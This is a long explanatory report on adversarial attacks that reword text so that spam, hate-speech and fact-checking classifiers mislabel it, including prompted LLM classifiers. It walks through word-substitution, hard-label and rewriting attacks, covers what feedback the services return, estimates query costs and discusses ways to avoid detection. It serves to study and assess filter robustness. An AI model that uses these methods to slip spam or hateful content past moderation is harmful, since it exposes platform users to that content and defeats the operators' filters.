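# Adversarial attacks on language-model classifiers: realistic attackers and small auxiliary datasets

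## Language models as text classifiers, and what an attack on one is

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, favourable or unfavourable film reviews, and hateful or harmless comments. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to a text that makes the program put it in a different category, although a human reader would not. Researchers first studied these attacks on models trained for a single sorting task. Much of the newer work concerns large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can do the same sorting without being trained for it. The main concern is that attackers will get past filters. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, describe a spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through, and a poster who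 does the same with a hateful comment on a social network.

### From a prompt to a label

An LLM produces text, so an LLM classifier consists of the model plus a prompt that states the task, a list of permitted labels, and a rule for converting the model's reply into a label. For example, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, gave several commercial LLMs a prompt that asked which of five categories fitted a text: very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative. The LLM replies with a word or two, and ordinary code matches the reply to one of the five classes. Sultana and colleagues call this kind of classifier zero-shot, which means that nobody trained the model on labelled examples of the task beforehand.

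Those five labels belong to SST5, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Research on attackers with few resources repeatedly uses it, along with Emotion, a collection of Twitter messages with six labels (sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise). *No Query, No Access* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, lists 2,210 test texts for SST5 and 2,000 for Emotion. Both are convenient public benchmarks, but neither resembles a filter that someone wants to get past. A film reviewer, for example, gains nothing when a program labels a negative review as positive.

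To build the older kind of classifier, a developer takes a smaller language model, often BERT (which Google released in 2018), adds a final layer with one output per category, and trains the whole model on labelled examples. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used about 9,000 examples for one set of film reviews and 560,000 for a set of Yelp reviews. For each text, the classifier returns one number per category, with the numbers adding up to one. It predicts the category with the highest number, so its answer is always one of the listed categories.

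An LLM can answer with a label that isn't on the list it was given, as in Wang and colleagues' example of an LLM that answers "Happy" when the list offers only "Joy". They call this "dynamic outputs", a term they also use when a classifier returns one label for some texts and three for others. Whoever writes the rule for converting answers into labels has to decide whether "Happy" counts as "Joy" or as an error, and that decision affects what an attacker has to achieve. The written answer also comes without numerical scores for the labels, unless the provider supplies them.

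In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) call BERT and four of its relatives "LLMs", and ran them all as trained classifiers with two fixed outputs. A result about "attacks on LLMs" may therefore concern this older kind of classifier, and it doesn't necessarily apply to a prompted chatbot.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

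The classifier under attack is the victim model, and a text whose label the attacker wants to change is a victim text. Jin and colleagues define success formally. Let X be the original text, X′ the altered one, and F the function that gives each text its label. Then X′ is a valid adversarial example if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity measure between 0 and 1, and ε is a floor that the researcher sets. The first condition requires a new label. The second is there to keep the meaning intact, and it is only a proxy for that: the same paper also asks that a human's verdict stay the same and that the sentence read naturally, and neither requirement appears in the formula.

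Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, also require the victim model to have classified the original text correctly. Suppose a service mislabels a hostile review as positive, and a one-word change switches the label to negative. The formula above counts the changed review as an adversarial example. The stricter definition does not, because the classifier was already wrong about the original. Roth and colleagues also note that researchers do not generally agree on which constraints an altered text should satisfy.

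A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one specific wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) explains this distinction and presents an untargeted method. The two kinds of attack are the same for a spam filter with two labels, but they differ on SST5, where changing "very negative" to "negative" is a success for an untargeted attack but doesn't help someone who wants a bad review to pass as a good one.

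A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Success rates mean little without one, because an attacker who can read a model's internal parameters and an attacker who can only post comments face very different problems. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can send it texts, with no limit on the number, and see both the predicted label and the confidence scores. Sultana and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who sees only the label and may not even know which LLM the service uses.

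### Putting a number on similarity

The similarity floor needs some way to compare two texts numerically, and the usual way is a text embedding. This is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that a pre-trained model computes for a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it gives 0. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

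A high similarity score between the embeddings of two texts is some evidence that they mean the same thing, but not proof. The score is especially rough for sentiment. "I loved the food" and "I hated the food" express opposite opinions, but a general-purpose embedding tends to put them close together because they have the same topic and almost the same words.

K-means clustering uses the same lists to group texts. It starts with k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It doesn't need labelled texts, so an attacker without labels may find it useful. Wang and colleagues use it with k = 3.

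### The word-substitution attack on one sentence

Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way pixel colors can, so attacks on text search through discrete replacements. Most change one word or part of a word at a time until the classifier's label changes. Roth and colleagues divide such an attack into four parts: a goal, a set of allowed changes, constraints on the result, and a search method. The standard example is TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues.

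This walk-through follows TextFooler's steps, with invented probabilities. Its example sentence, "Mike hate [sic] this awful food", comes from Wang and colleagues, who use it to illustrate an attack of their own. Suppose a trained classifier with two labels gives the sentence 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive.

The attacker first ranks the words. She deletes each one in turn, sends the shortened sentence to the victim model, and records how much the probability of "negative" falls. If the deletion flips the label, she adds the rise in the new label's probability to that drop.

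| Word deleted | Probability of "negative" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Mike | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| hate | 0.45 (label flips) | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| this | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| awful | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| food | 0.88 | 0.02 |

TextFooler skips very common words such as "this" whatever their score, to avoid wrecking the grammar. "Hate" comes first, then "awful".

She then collects up to 50 candidate synonyms for "hate", which are words whose vectors have a cosine similarity with its vector above 0.7. She drops any that are a different part of speech, tries each of the rest in the sentence, and discards those that push the sentence's similarity to the original below the floor. She then runs the victim model on the sentence with each remaining candidate. Suppose "detest" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.71 and "abhor" lowers it to 0.64. Neither flips the label, so she keeps "abhor", which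 lowers the probability more, and moves on to "awful". "Dreadful" gives 0.58 and "lousy" gives 0.47, which flips the label to positive. The attack ends with "Mike abhor this lousy food". If several candidates had flipped the label, she would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest to the original. If she had run out of words to replace before the label flipped, the attack would have failed.

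How far an attack can change the text depends on the similarity threshold and on which version of the text the check uses for comparison. Jin and colleagues write that their check compares each candidate with the original sentence, but their pseudocode compares it with the latest altered version. Under that reading, several small changes can add up to a large one without failing the check. Wang and colleagues compare against the original and stop altering the text once its similarity falls to 0.94, while Roth and colleagues, who generate whole paraphrases, require at least 0.8. The two thresholds aren't comparable because the teams used different embedding models.

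Vitorino and colleagues give an example of drift in a film review. The original praises a director for supplying action and suspense with "tremendous skill". An attack called BERTAttack replaced "opportunity" with "need", "suspense" with "screenplay" and "tremendous" with "most", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive with 100% confidence to negative with 80% confidence. A reader would probably still guess that the reviewer liked the film, but "supplies with most skill" is not quite natural English. The researchers acknowledge that people monitoring the system would notice such replacements more easily.

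The procedure works very well against trained classifiers. Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words on average. The method in *SEP-Attack* (2026) still follows the same basic steps of fixing an order in which to replace words and then narrowing down the candidates, but it does this on other models before it attacks the victim model.

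It is less clear whether simple alterations also work on LLM classifiers. Sultana and colleagues tested PromptAttack, an earlier method in which an LLM alters the text by fixed recipes such as typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases. On five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as victim models, it never succeeded on more than 1.15% of the texts. Their own method, Dynamic Deceptor, succeeded on between 47% and 97% of texts against GPT-4o. It uses one LLM to work out why the victim model chose its label and others to rewrite the text based on that analysis, for up to eight rounds of feedback. They take the gap between the two methods as a sign that unguided changes have stopped working on strong models. That seems right, but Dynamic Deceptor has more freedom to recast whole sentences as well as better guidance, so the comparison doesn't isolate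 the effect of guidance. It also doesn't test TextFooler, whose word ranking is itself a form of guidance.

### What the procedure takes for granted

Percentages like these are attack success rates. In its simplest form, the attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of texts attacked, so an attacker who tries 100 texts and changes the label of 40 has a rate of 40%. Studies differ in which texts they count and what they treat as a success, and these differences will be important later in this report.

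Anyone can download for free the word vectors, lists of common words and embedding models that the attacker used on Mike's sentence. But the probabilities come from the victim model, which may not return them. If it returns only the label "negative", then deleting "awful" and getting "negative" again doesn't show whether the word counted for a little or for nothing, so the ranking step has very little information to use.

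Such an attack also has to query the classifier repeatedly. The invented example took ten queries: one for the full sentence, five for the deletions and four for the synonyms. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. Vitorino and colleagues doubt that an attacker could send so many near-identical texts to a live system, and they suggest that a service could watch for that pattern and block it. A spammer who faces a real filter may see no probabilities and get only a few tries, or none.

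## What a deployed service lets an attacker see and do

Whether an attacker could carry out the attack on Mike's sentence against a real filter depends on what the filter returns when she sends it a text. Researchers use this to sort attackers into four levels of access.

### Four grades of access

Let p(X) be the probabilities that a classifier computes for a text X, and let F(X), as before, be the label it assigns. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. She can run the model on her own computer, read p(X) for any text, and compute gradients, which measure how much p(X) would change if the numbers that represent a word shifted slightly. A soft-label attacker can only send texts to the classifier and see p(X) for each one. A hard-label attacker can also send texts, but sees only F(X). A zero-query attacker sends nothing to the classifier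 until she submits the finished text.

| Step of the attack | White-box | Soft-label | Hard-label | Zero-query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the words | Gradients cover all words in one pass | One query per word | Shows only words whose deletion flips the label | Needs a surrogate model or a guess |
| Collect synonyms and check similarity | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Choose between synonyms | Free trials on her own computer | Keeps the one that lowers the probability most | Can't compare synonyms that leave the label alone | Needs a surrogate model or a guess |
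| Know when to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Studies use "black-box" for different levels of access. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, reserve it for attackers who see only the model's answer, and call the soft-label setting grey-box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, call their attack black-box although it uses the victim model's probabilities.

With hard labels, the ranking step on Mike's sentence would identify "hate" and leave the other four words tied. "Detest" and "abhor" would also tie, since neither flips the label, so the attacker would have no reason to keep either. In a long review, where no single deletion flips the label, the ranking step leaves every word tied.

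Earlier hard-label attacks, as Formento and colleagues describe, therefore began by replacing many words until the label flipped, then repaired the text while checking that the label stayed flipped. For example, the attacker might start from "Michael abhor this lousy meal", which the classifier labels positive. She restores "Mike" and then "food", and the label stays positive. When she restores "hate", the label goes back to negative, so she keeps "abhor". Every check uses a query, but the returned label is now informative because the text is close to the point where the label changes.

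White-box access gives an attacker only limited help with text. An attacker can use the gradient to shift a word's embedding, but the result usually doesn't match any real word exactly. Formento and colleagues point out that substituting the nearest real word tends to produce unnatural sentences that drift from the original meaning.

### What the provider of the model returns

Many services with an LLM classifier rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google through an API, an interface that lets a program send text and receive the reply. Some APIs can return log-probabilities, or logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. If the reply is "negative" with a logprob of −0.105, the model gave that word a probability of e^(−0.105), or 0.90. A caller who also gets logprobs for the competing labels has something close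 to soft labels.

OpenAI's newer models often don't supply logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer had to drop the logprobs request after moving a service from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. A contributor to another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers.) The writer of a third post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned them with reasoning switched off, but sent an empty list once the developer turned on Structured Outputs, which forces the reply into a fixed format. Developers who want every reply to come from a fixed list of labels have good reason to use that mode.

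These are users' reports about models that OpenAI has since superseded. In its official reference for *Create chat completion*, OpenAI warns only that support for options differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In its guide to reasoning models, as of November 2026, it recommended GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. That model rejects requests to switch reasoning off, so if the older rule still holds, it returns no logprobs to anyone. However, OpenAI lists classification in the same guide among the common uses for running a model without reasoning. An operator who sorts millions of messages might well pick a smaller or older model, which may still return logprobs.

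The evidence for Google's models is thinner. A respondent in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* wrote that Gemini did not yet support logprobs through the OpenAI-compatible interface. This does not establish what Google's own interface returns.

Operators of moderation classifiers generally want a score on which to set a threshold. Chen and colleagues read such a score from Llama-Guard-4-12B, Meta's classifier for unsafe prompts. Meta publishes the weights, so an attacker who knows that a service uses this classifier has white-box access to that part of the service.

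### The service around the model

An attacker sees only what the service's operator decides to show, which may be less than the operator receives from the provider. For example, the operator may receive a probability of 0.97 for "spam" but show the sender only a refusal. The operator also writes the prompt and the list of labels, and may add blocklists, a search for evidence, or human reviewers, without publishing any of it.

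An attacker can open her own account with the same provider, write her own prompt, and test attacks on the model without the operator's additions as often as she likes, without sending any queries to the deployed service. Her copy serves as a surrogate model, and how good it is depends on whether she has guessed the right model and how much those additions change the answers.

An experiment with older classifiers suggests that adding a single step hidden from the attacker can greatly reduce her success. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, gave the attacker an exact local copy of a website's classifier. She altered the text using the copy and submitted only the final version to the website. The website had added a step that her copy lacked, called Sample Shielding, which draws 100 random samples from the text, each containing 30% of it, classifies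 them all, and takes a majority vote. Because attacks such as TextFooler change only around a tenth of the words, many samples contain few altered words or none. On long film reviews with BERT as the classifier, TextFooler's success rate fell from 99% to 14% when the website sampled whole sentences.

The researchers also told the attacker about the random sampling and let her build it into her copy of the classifier. She did even worse, succeeding on 10% of texts or fewer in all but one of the combinations they tried, because the sampling made the feedback from her copy unreliable. They tested trained classifiers, and an LLM that reads a third of a message might behave differently. But the attacker in this experiment had a perfect copy, while an attacker who had to guess someone's prompt would not.

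Some classifiers don't even explain their labels, and return a bare 0 or 1. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, show how an investigator could work out what such labels mean from hard labels alone. The procedure goes like this:

- Take words from WordNet, a large dictionary of related words, and have an open LLM write a sentence around each. Send every sentence to the classifier and group the sentences by the label that comes back.
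- Turn a sentence into an embedding, add random noise, and turn the result back into a paraphrase. Find the largest amount of noise at which the paraphrases still get the same label at least, say, 70% of the time.
- Keep the sentences that tolerate a lot of noise, lie near the centre of their own group and lie far from the others. Have an LLM propose a word or phrase that describes them, and check the phrase with a second model that tests whether the sentences imply it.

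Across five trained classifiers, newly generated sentences received the intended label 92.24% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure whether the method named the labels correctly. For an emotion classifier, the names were nearly perfect ("joy, cheerfulness" for joy). For a spam filter, the method described spam as "irrationality, trustlessness" and legitimate mail as "brightness, cleanliness", and few people would guess from those descriptions that the classifier was a spam filter.

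Du and colleagues present this as a tool for auditors, but an attacker could use it too. It takes many queries because each noise level needs a batch of paraphrases, and the classifier has to return a label for every query.

### Filters that only act

Many deployed filters never return a label to the user. A social network may delete a comment that its classifier labels hateful, and the poster learns only that the comment is gone. A mail provider moves a message to the spam folder without telling the sender.

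An attacker can often infer a kind of hard label even when the service doesn't return one. She can check from a second account whether her comment is visible, or send a test message to her own mailbox with the same provider and see which folder it lands in. This signal is coarser than a label because she can't distinguish categories that have the same consequence. If a filter has six labels but only two consequences, she learns only which consequence occurred. The signal is also less reliable, because other users may have reported a missing comment or a moderator may have removed it by hand, and a comment that is still up after an hour may not have been checked yet.

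Failed attempts are also riskier on a deployed service, because each one is a real post on a real account, and each removal may bring a suspension closer. On a rented model, a wrong guess costs only a fraction of a cent. The attacker needs no separate final step on the deployed service, though, since the first version that survives is already the finished attack.

Such a filter gives an attacker something between hard-label and zero-query access, depending on how many removals an account can have before it is shut down. Rusert and Srinivasan's attacker submits only one finished text, which matches the strictest case. But in their experiments she has an exact copy of the classifier, which a spammer almost certainly does not.

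### The argument against many queries

Papers on low-budget attacks tend to argue that a realistic attacker can make few queries or none. Their reasoning is that TextFooler and similar attacks need hundreds of queries for each text, while queries cost money, services limit them, and a stream of nearly identical texts exposes the attacker. Any one of these three obstacles, if severe enough, would support that conclusion, so each needs checking.

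At GPT-4o prices, the queries needed to attack one review would cost about 11 cents for a 20-word review and roughly $2.25 for a 215-word one. These estimates use the query counts of Jin and colleagues, who needed on average 166 queries for the shorter reviews and 1,134 for the longer ones. The prices come from *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026), which lists $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Assuming a 100-token prompt, 30 tokens for a 20-word review and a 2-token answer, one query costs about $0.0007. Bethany, Choo and colleagues nevertheless write that charges per call make extensive trial and error "prohibitively expensive".

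Reasoning models cost more because OpenAI bills their hidden reasoning tokens as output. It says one reply can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. An extra 300 tokens per query would raise the bill for the short review from 11 cents to about 86 cents, and an extra 10,000 would raise it to $25. That would be a lot for one film review, though a model seems unlikely to need 10,000 tokens to classify one. A spammer who can send the same successful message to a million people could afford any of these sums. If she attacks a service instead of a rented model, the operator pays for the queries.

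Rate limits mostly slow an attacker down. At 60 queries a minute, 1,134 queries take 19 minutes. Researchers in this field have cited a cap of 50 messages a day on OpenAI's o1-mini, under which the same attack would take 23 days. But that cap applied to the ChatGPT app. API customers pay by the token under separate limits, so the cap need not affect an attacker with an API account. Strict daily limits would matter most for texts that soon go out of date, such as a false claim about this morning's news.

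Detection seems to me the strongest of the three obstacles, though it has the least evidence behind it. Rusert and Srinivasan assert that a website could easily recognise hundreds of versions of one text, and Vitorino and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither team tested a detector. An attacker could spread queries over several accounts and mix in unrelated texts. Honest users also send near-duplicates, as when a company mails the same invoice template to all its customers, so a crude detector would flag honest users too.

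Some indirect evidence suggests that providers monitor queries. Chen and colleagues, who also tried to provoke harmful replies from chatbots, left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because even a handful of such prompts might get their account banned. But the content of those prompts breaks the provider's rules, unlike that of two hundred versions of a restaurant review.

So the argument holds well for a service that ties each query to an account and has a reason to look for patterns, but poorly for a rented model. In both cases an attacker can still send some queries, since a few dozen varied texts over a week would look like ordinary use. Wang and colleagues' attacker asks the service to label fifty texts, which would fit within that range.

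### Attacks built for small budgets

Several recent attacks try to make do with less, and they economise on different things.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, accept hard labels and try to waste fewer queries. They set three budgets for each dataset, based on TextFooler's average use in their own tests. For short film reviews the budgets are 50, 100 and 150 queries, and for long ones 400, 700 and 1,000, and every query counts, including those spent on finding a starting point. The attack begins from a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label. It then repeatedly picks one of the altered words at random, swaps in another synonym, and decides whether the new candidate deserves a query. For a current text x and a candidate x′, the acceptance rate is

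α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)]).

π multiplies two scores. One reflects how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. The other measures the candidate's quality as a weighted sum, with half the weight on restoring original words, a quarter on similarity of meaning, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The g terms favour moves towards texts closer to the original. The attack queries the victim model only if α exceeds a random number, so a calculation on the attacker's computer rejects most poor candidates without a query. This procedure is a version of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly.

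With BERT as the victim model and a limit of 50 queries, LBA succeeded on 90.66% of short reviews, against 13.69% for TextFooler. TextFooler does far worse even though it has access to the model's probabilities, because it uses many of its queries to rank words. All the hard-label attacks in the comparison have the same 90.66% success rate because they share a random starting procedure, which determines whether the label flips within the query limit. LBA changed fewer words than the others, 14% against 22% for the next best hard-label attack.

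With GPT-4o as the victim model, success fell to about 72% on short reviews with 50 queries and about 51% on Yelp reviews with 200, and LBA changed 20% and 22% of the words, respectively. In one restaurant review, it replaced the "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks", which helped fool LLaMA 2. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered short reviews from attacks on BERT with 100 queries. The volunteers gave the original label 70.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for long reviews. A substantial share of the successful attacks on short texts therefore probably changed what the review meant to a human reader.

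Formento and colleagues try to recover the missing probabilities by asking the model how confident it is. The attacker prompts the model for several guesses at the label, then makes a second call asking it to rate its confidence in each guess on a scale from "Lowest" (1 point) to "Highest" (5 points). If the model makes six guesses, four of them "negative" with "High" confidence (4 points) and two "positive" with "Low" (2 points), then "negative" gets 16 of 20 points, or a probability of 0.80, ignoring some small constants that the method adds. The attacker then swaps in a synonym and asks again. If the estimate drops, she keeps the swap; otherwise she tries something else. She can change at most five words.

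This restores the guidance that TextFooler relied on. In tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on film reviews, news topics and yes-or-no questions, the researchers report more successes with fewer queries than SSPAttack, an earlier hard-label method that starts from a heavily altered text. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) extends the idea by having the model pick the best of several altered versions instead of stating its confidence. The paper also cautions that stated confidence depends on how the prompt frames the question and is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

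The attacker has to write the prompt to elicit the model's confidence. She can do this with a rented model, but a spam filter already has a prompt and returns only a verdict. Confidence elicitation would work against a deployed classifier only if the operator displayed the model's confidence to users. Formento and colleagues expect this to become more common, for example in medical software, where a doctor wants to know the system's confidence.

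RL-ATTACK shifts work from the attack itself to an earlier training stage. Chen and colleagues start with BERT, which can fill in blanked-out words, and train a small part of it to suggest replacements that hurt one victim model. They use reinforcement learning, in which the attacker model makes random changes and receives a reward for the good ones. By default the reward is the drop in the victim model's probability for the correct label. To attack a new text, the method ranks the words as TextFooler does and tries up to 40 suggestions for each of the top three.

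The task was language inference, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, changing the final full stop to a "g", so that "people." became "peopleg", flipped the answer. The attack reduced the victim models' accuracy to 2.03% on one benchmark and below 1% on two others, using an average of 13 to 16 queries per text.

Those averages leave out the queries spent on training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they train against inexpensive models on their own machines. They don't report the number of training queries for language inference. For their chatbot experiments, they trained on 16,776 prompts, and even at one query per prompt that is about a thousand times the 13 to 16 queries they report per attack. An attacker who could send that many queries to the real service would not be short of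 queries. An attacker who trains on a copy relies on the attack transferring to the real service, which the language-inference experiments don't test because they train against and attack the same BERT classifiers.

The training also contributes less than one would expect from the headline, because the same procedure with plain BERT, before any training, already cut accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.73%. The victims are BERT classifiers that return full probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about a prompted LLM that answers in one word.

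Bethany and colleagues give the attacker the least access of the four, a yes or no on ten attempts per text. Their targets are systems that check political claims against evidence from the web and answer true or false. Three use LLMs: the research system Verifact, another research system they call ICL, and the commercial service Perplexity. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that matches keywords. The attack uses two copies of GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim, and the other reads the record of failed attempts and revises the instructions for the next attempt. A rewrite counts only if it passes two automatic similarity checks, a check by GPT-4o that the core assertion is the same, and a check that it reads well.

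| Target | Rewriting with revised instructions | Rewriting with fixed instructions | Best word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.34% | 35.92% | 2.18% |
| ICL | 30.35% | 20.11% | 3.90% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 14.55% | 1.16% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 95.02% | 26.56% |

These percentages come from a single run and appear to count only the claims that a system judged correctly at first. For Perplexity that would be 86 out of 431, although Bethany and colleagues give the sample as 500.

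The successful rewrites were 28 to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read, and they often used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". This worries me more than the sample size. "The senator reportedly took the money" is a weaker claim than "The senator took the money", and a fact-checker could reasonably treat the two differently. The researchers had people judge 200 pairs of claims to set the similarity thresholds, but nobody checked the successful rewrites. Some of the 20 to 40% may therefore be claims whose meaning changed.

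The attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, mostly or entirely for GPT-4o calls. By the arithmetic above, that is several times the price of TextFooler's 166 queries to the same model on a short review, so query count is a poor guide to cost. Of the attack's eventual successes, 60 to 75% came within four attempts.

The comparison with word-level attacks is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. TextFooler and the other three baselines need probabilities, which the fact-checking systems don't return, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a surrogate model, a BERT-type classifier they had trained on an older collection of political claims. The rewriting attack got up to ten answers from the real target. They argue that the version with fixed instructions separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of querying the target, since it still succeeds 14.55 to 35.92% of the time without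 the optimisation. But that version also gets up to ten answers from the target and can stop as soon as one rewrite works. Revising the instructions is therefore not the main source of the advantage, but it remains unclear how much comes from rewriting whole sentences and how much from being able to try again. A fairer test would send only the first rewrite of each claim to the target and count how many get through. The word-level attacks had only one attempt, and with a surrogate trained on thousands of labelled claims, they got past the LLM-based systems less than 4% of the time.

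## Auxiliary data: what it is and where an attacker would get it

Auxiliary data are texts that an attacker has and uses to prepare an attack, other than the text she is altering. Usually she trains a surrogate model on them, alters her text until the surrogate changes its answer, and hopes for transfer, meaning that the victim model changes its answer too. For the word-level attacks that did so badly against the fact-checking systems, the researchers trained the surrogate on thousands of labelled political claims, a collection few attackers would have.

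Whether an attacker could get auxiliary data depends on which texts it consists of, and researchers use the term for different things. Wang and colleagues define it as external datasets for training surrogates, such as training texts with their labels, but the auxiliary data in their own attack consists of fifty of the victim texts.

### Five kinds of text

Consider a filter that sorts comments into hateful and harmless. Someone who wants to prepare an attack on it could use any of the following:

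- The victim model's training data, meaning the labelled comments on which the operator trained the filter. A prompted LLM has no such set, apart from any examples that the operator put in the prompt.
- Labelled data from the same task, such as a public collection of comments that other people have marked as hateful or harmless. Those people may draw the line in a different place from the operator.
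- Unlabelled victim texts, meaning the comments that the attacker wants to post. She doesn't know what the filter makes of them.
- Texts from the same domain, such as other people's comments on the same site. She has no wish to alter these.
- Texts that the service has labelled, meaning any of the above once she has submitted them and written down the answers. These labels include the filter's mistakes, and a good surrogate should copy those as well.

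Experiments often give the attacker very good data with little discussion of it. In *SEP-Attack*, the attacker prepares without the victim model or its outputs. But when the victim is BERT, she has four other classifiers for the same dataset (ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and TextCNN) to use as surrogates. A spammer facing a private filter has no such models.

### A taxonomy of what attackers hold

The most careful attempt to sort these assumptions comes from work on images. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classified 164 attacks on image classifiers. ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey common in security research.) They use four dimensions:

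- Query access: either the attacker can query the model before she sends her final input, or she can't.
- Feedback: hard labels, scores for the few likeliest labels, or scores for all of them. An API that returns logprobs for a handful of competing answers belongs in the middle group.
- Quality of the initial auxiliary data: how far it overlaps with the victim's training data, both in the kind of input and in the set of labels. The grades are none, partial and complete.
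- Quantity of the initial auxiliary data: sufficient or insufficient to train a useful model. Suya and colleagues leave the threshold open, but suggest that it could be the point at which a surrogate's accuracy comes within some margin of the victim's.

The word "initial" distinguishes what the attacker starts with from what she learns by querying. The five kinds of text fit in roughly as follows.

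| Kind of text | Queries needed to obtain it | Quality | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's training data | None | Complete overlap | Sufficient |
| Labelled data, same task | None | Partial to complete | Often sufficient |
| Unlabelled victim texts | None | Varies with the attacker | Usually insufficient |
| Same-domain texts | None | Partial | Plentiful, but without labels |
| Texts labelled by the service | One per text | That of the texts she submits | Limited by the query budget |

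The quality dimension needs some adjustment for prompted LLMs. Suya and colleagues measure quality by overlap with the victim's training data, and name GPT-4 as a model whose training data outsiders don't know. GPT-4's training data surely includes many film reviews, so a set of film reviews would overlap with it heavily, but an attacker would learn little from that overlap about how a particular prompt separates "negative" from "very negative". For an LLM classifier, the relevant overlap is with the texts the service sorts and with its list of labels.

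Query access and feedback together give four settings, since an attacker without queries gets no feedback. Combining these with three grades of data quality and two of quantity gives 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Those 12 include all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the victim's. They call this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario", because almost anyone can gather a lot of roughly similar material from the internet. For the comment filter, this material would be a few thousand comments from other sites.

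They treat pre-trained models separately. An attacker can download a model that someone else trained on data like the victim's, and so benefit from that data without having it. This matters a great deal for text, where good pre-trained models are free. An attacker who fine-tunes BERT on fifty reviews also benefits from the much larger body of English text that BERT was trained on, so "fifty texts" understates what she has.

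The taxonomy does not cover whether the auxiliary texts are the same ones the attacker will alter.

### How image attacks came to need so little data

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker could start with a small seed set and let the victim model supply the rest. They call the surrogate a "substitute". Their main target was a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, and which returned only labels. The attack runs in rounds:

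- Collect a small set of images, S₀, and ask the service to label them.
- Train a surrogate F on the labelled images.
- Make one new image from each image in the set, by nudging every pixel in the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive.
- Send the new images for labelling, add them to the set, and train again.

In symbols, the set grows by

S₍ρ+1₎ = {x + λ · sgn(J_F[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ.

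Here Õ(x) is the service's label for x, and J_F[Õ(x)] is how much the surrogate's score for that label changes with each pixel. The function sgn keeps only the direction of the change, and λ is the step size, 0.1 in the main experiments. The set doubles each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also describe a version that needs fewer queries, which stops doubling after a few rounds and then adds a fixed number of images per round. For example, with three rounds of doubling and then three rounds of 400 new images each, 100 seeds would grow to 2,000.

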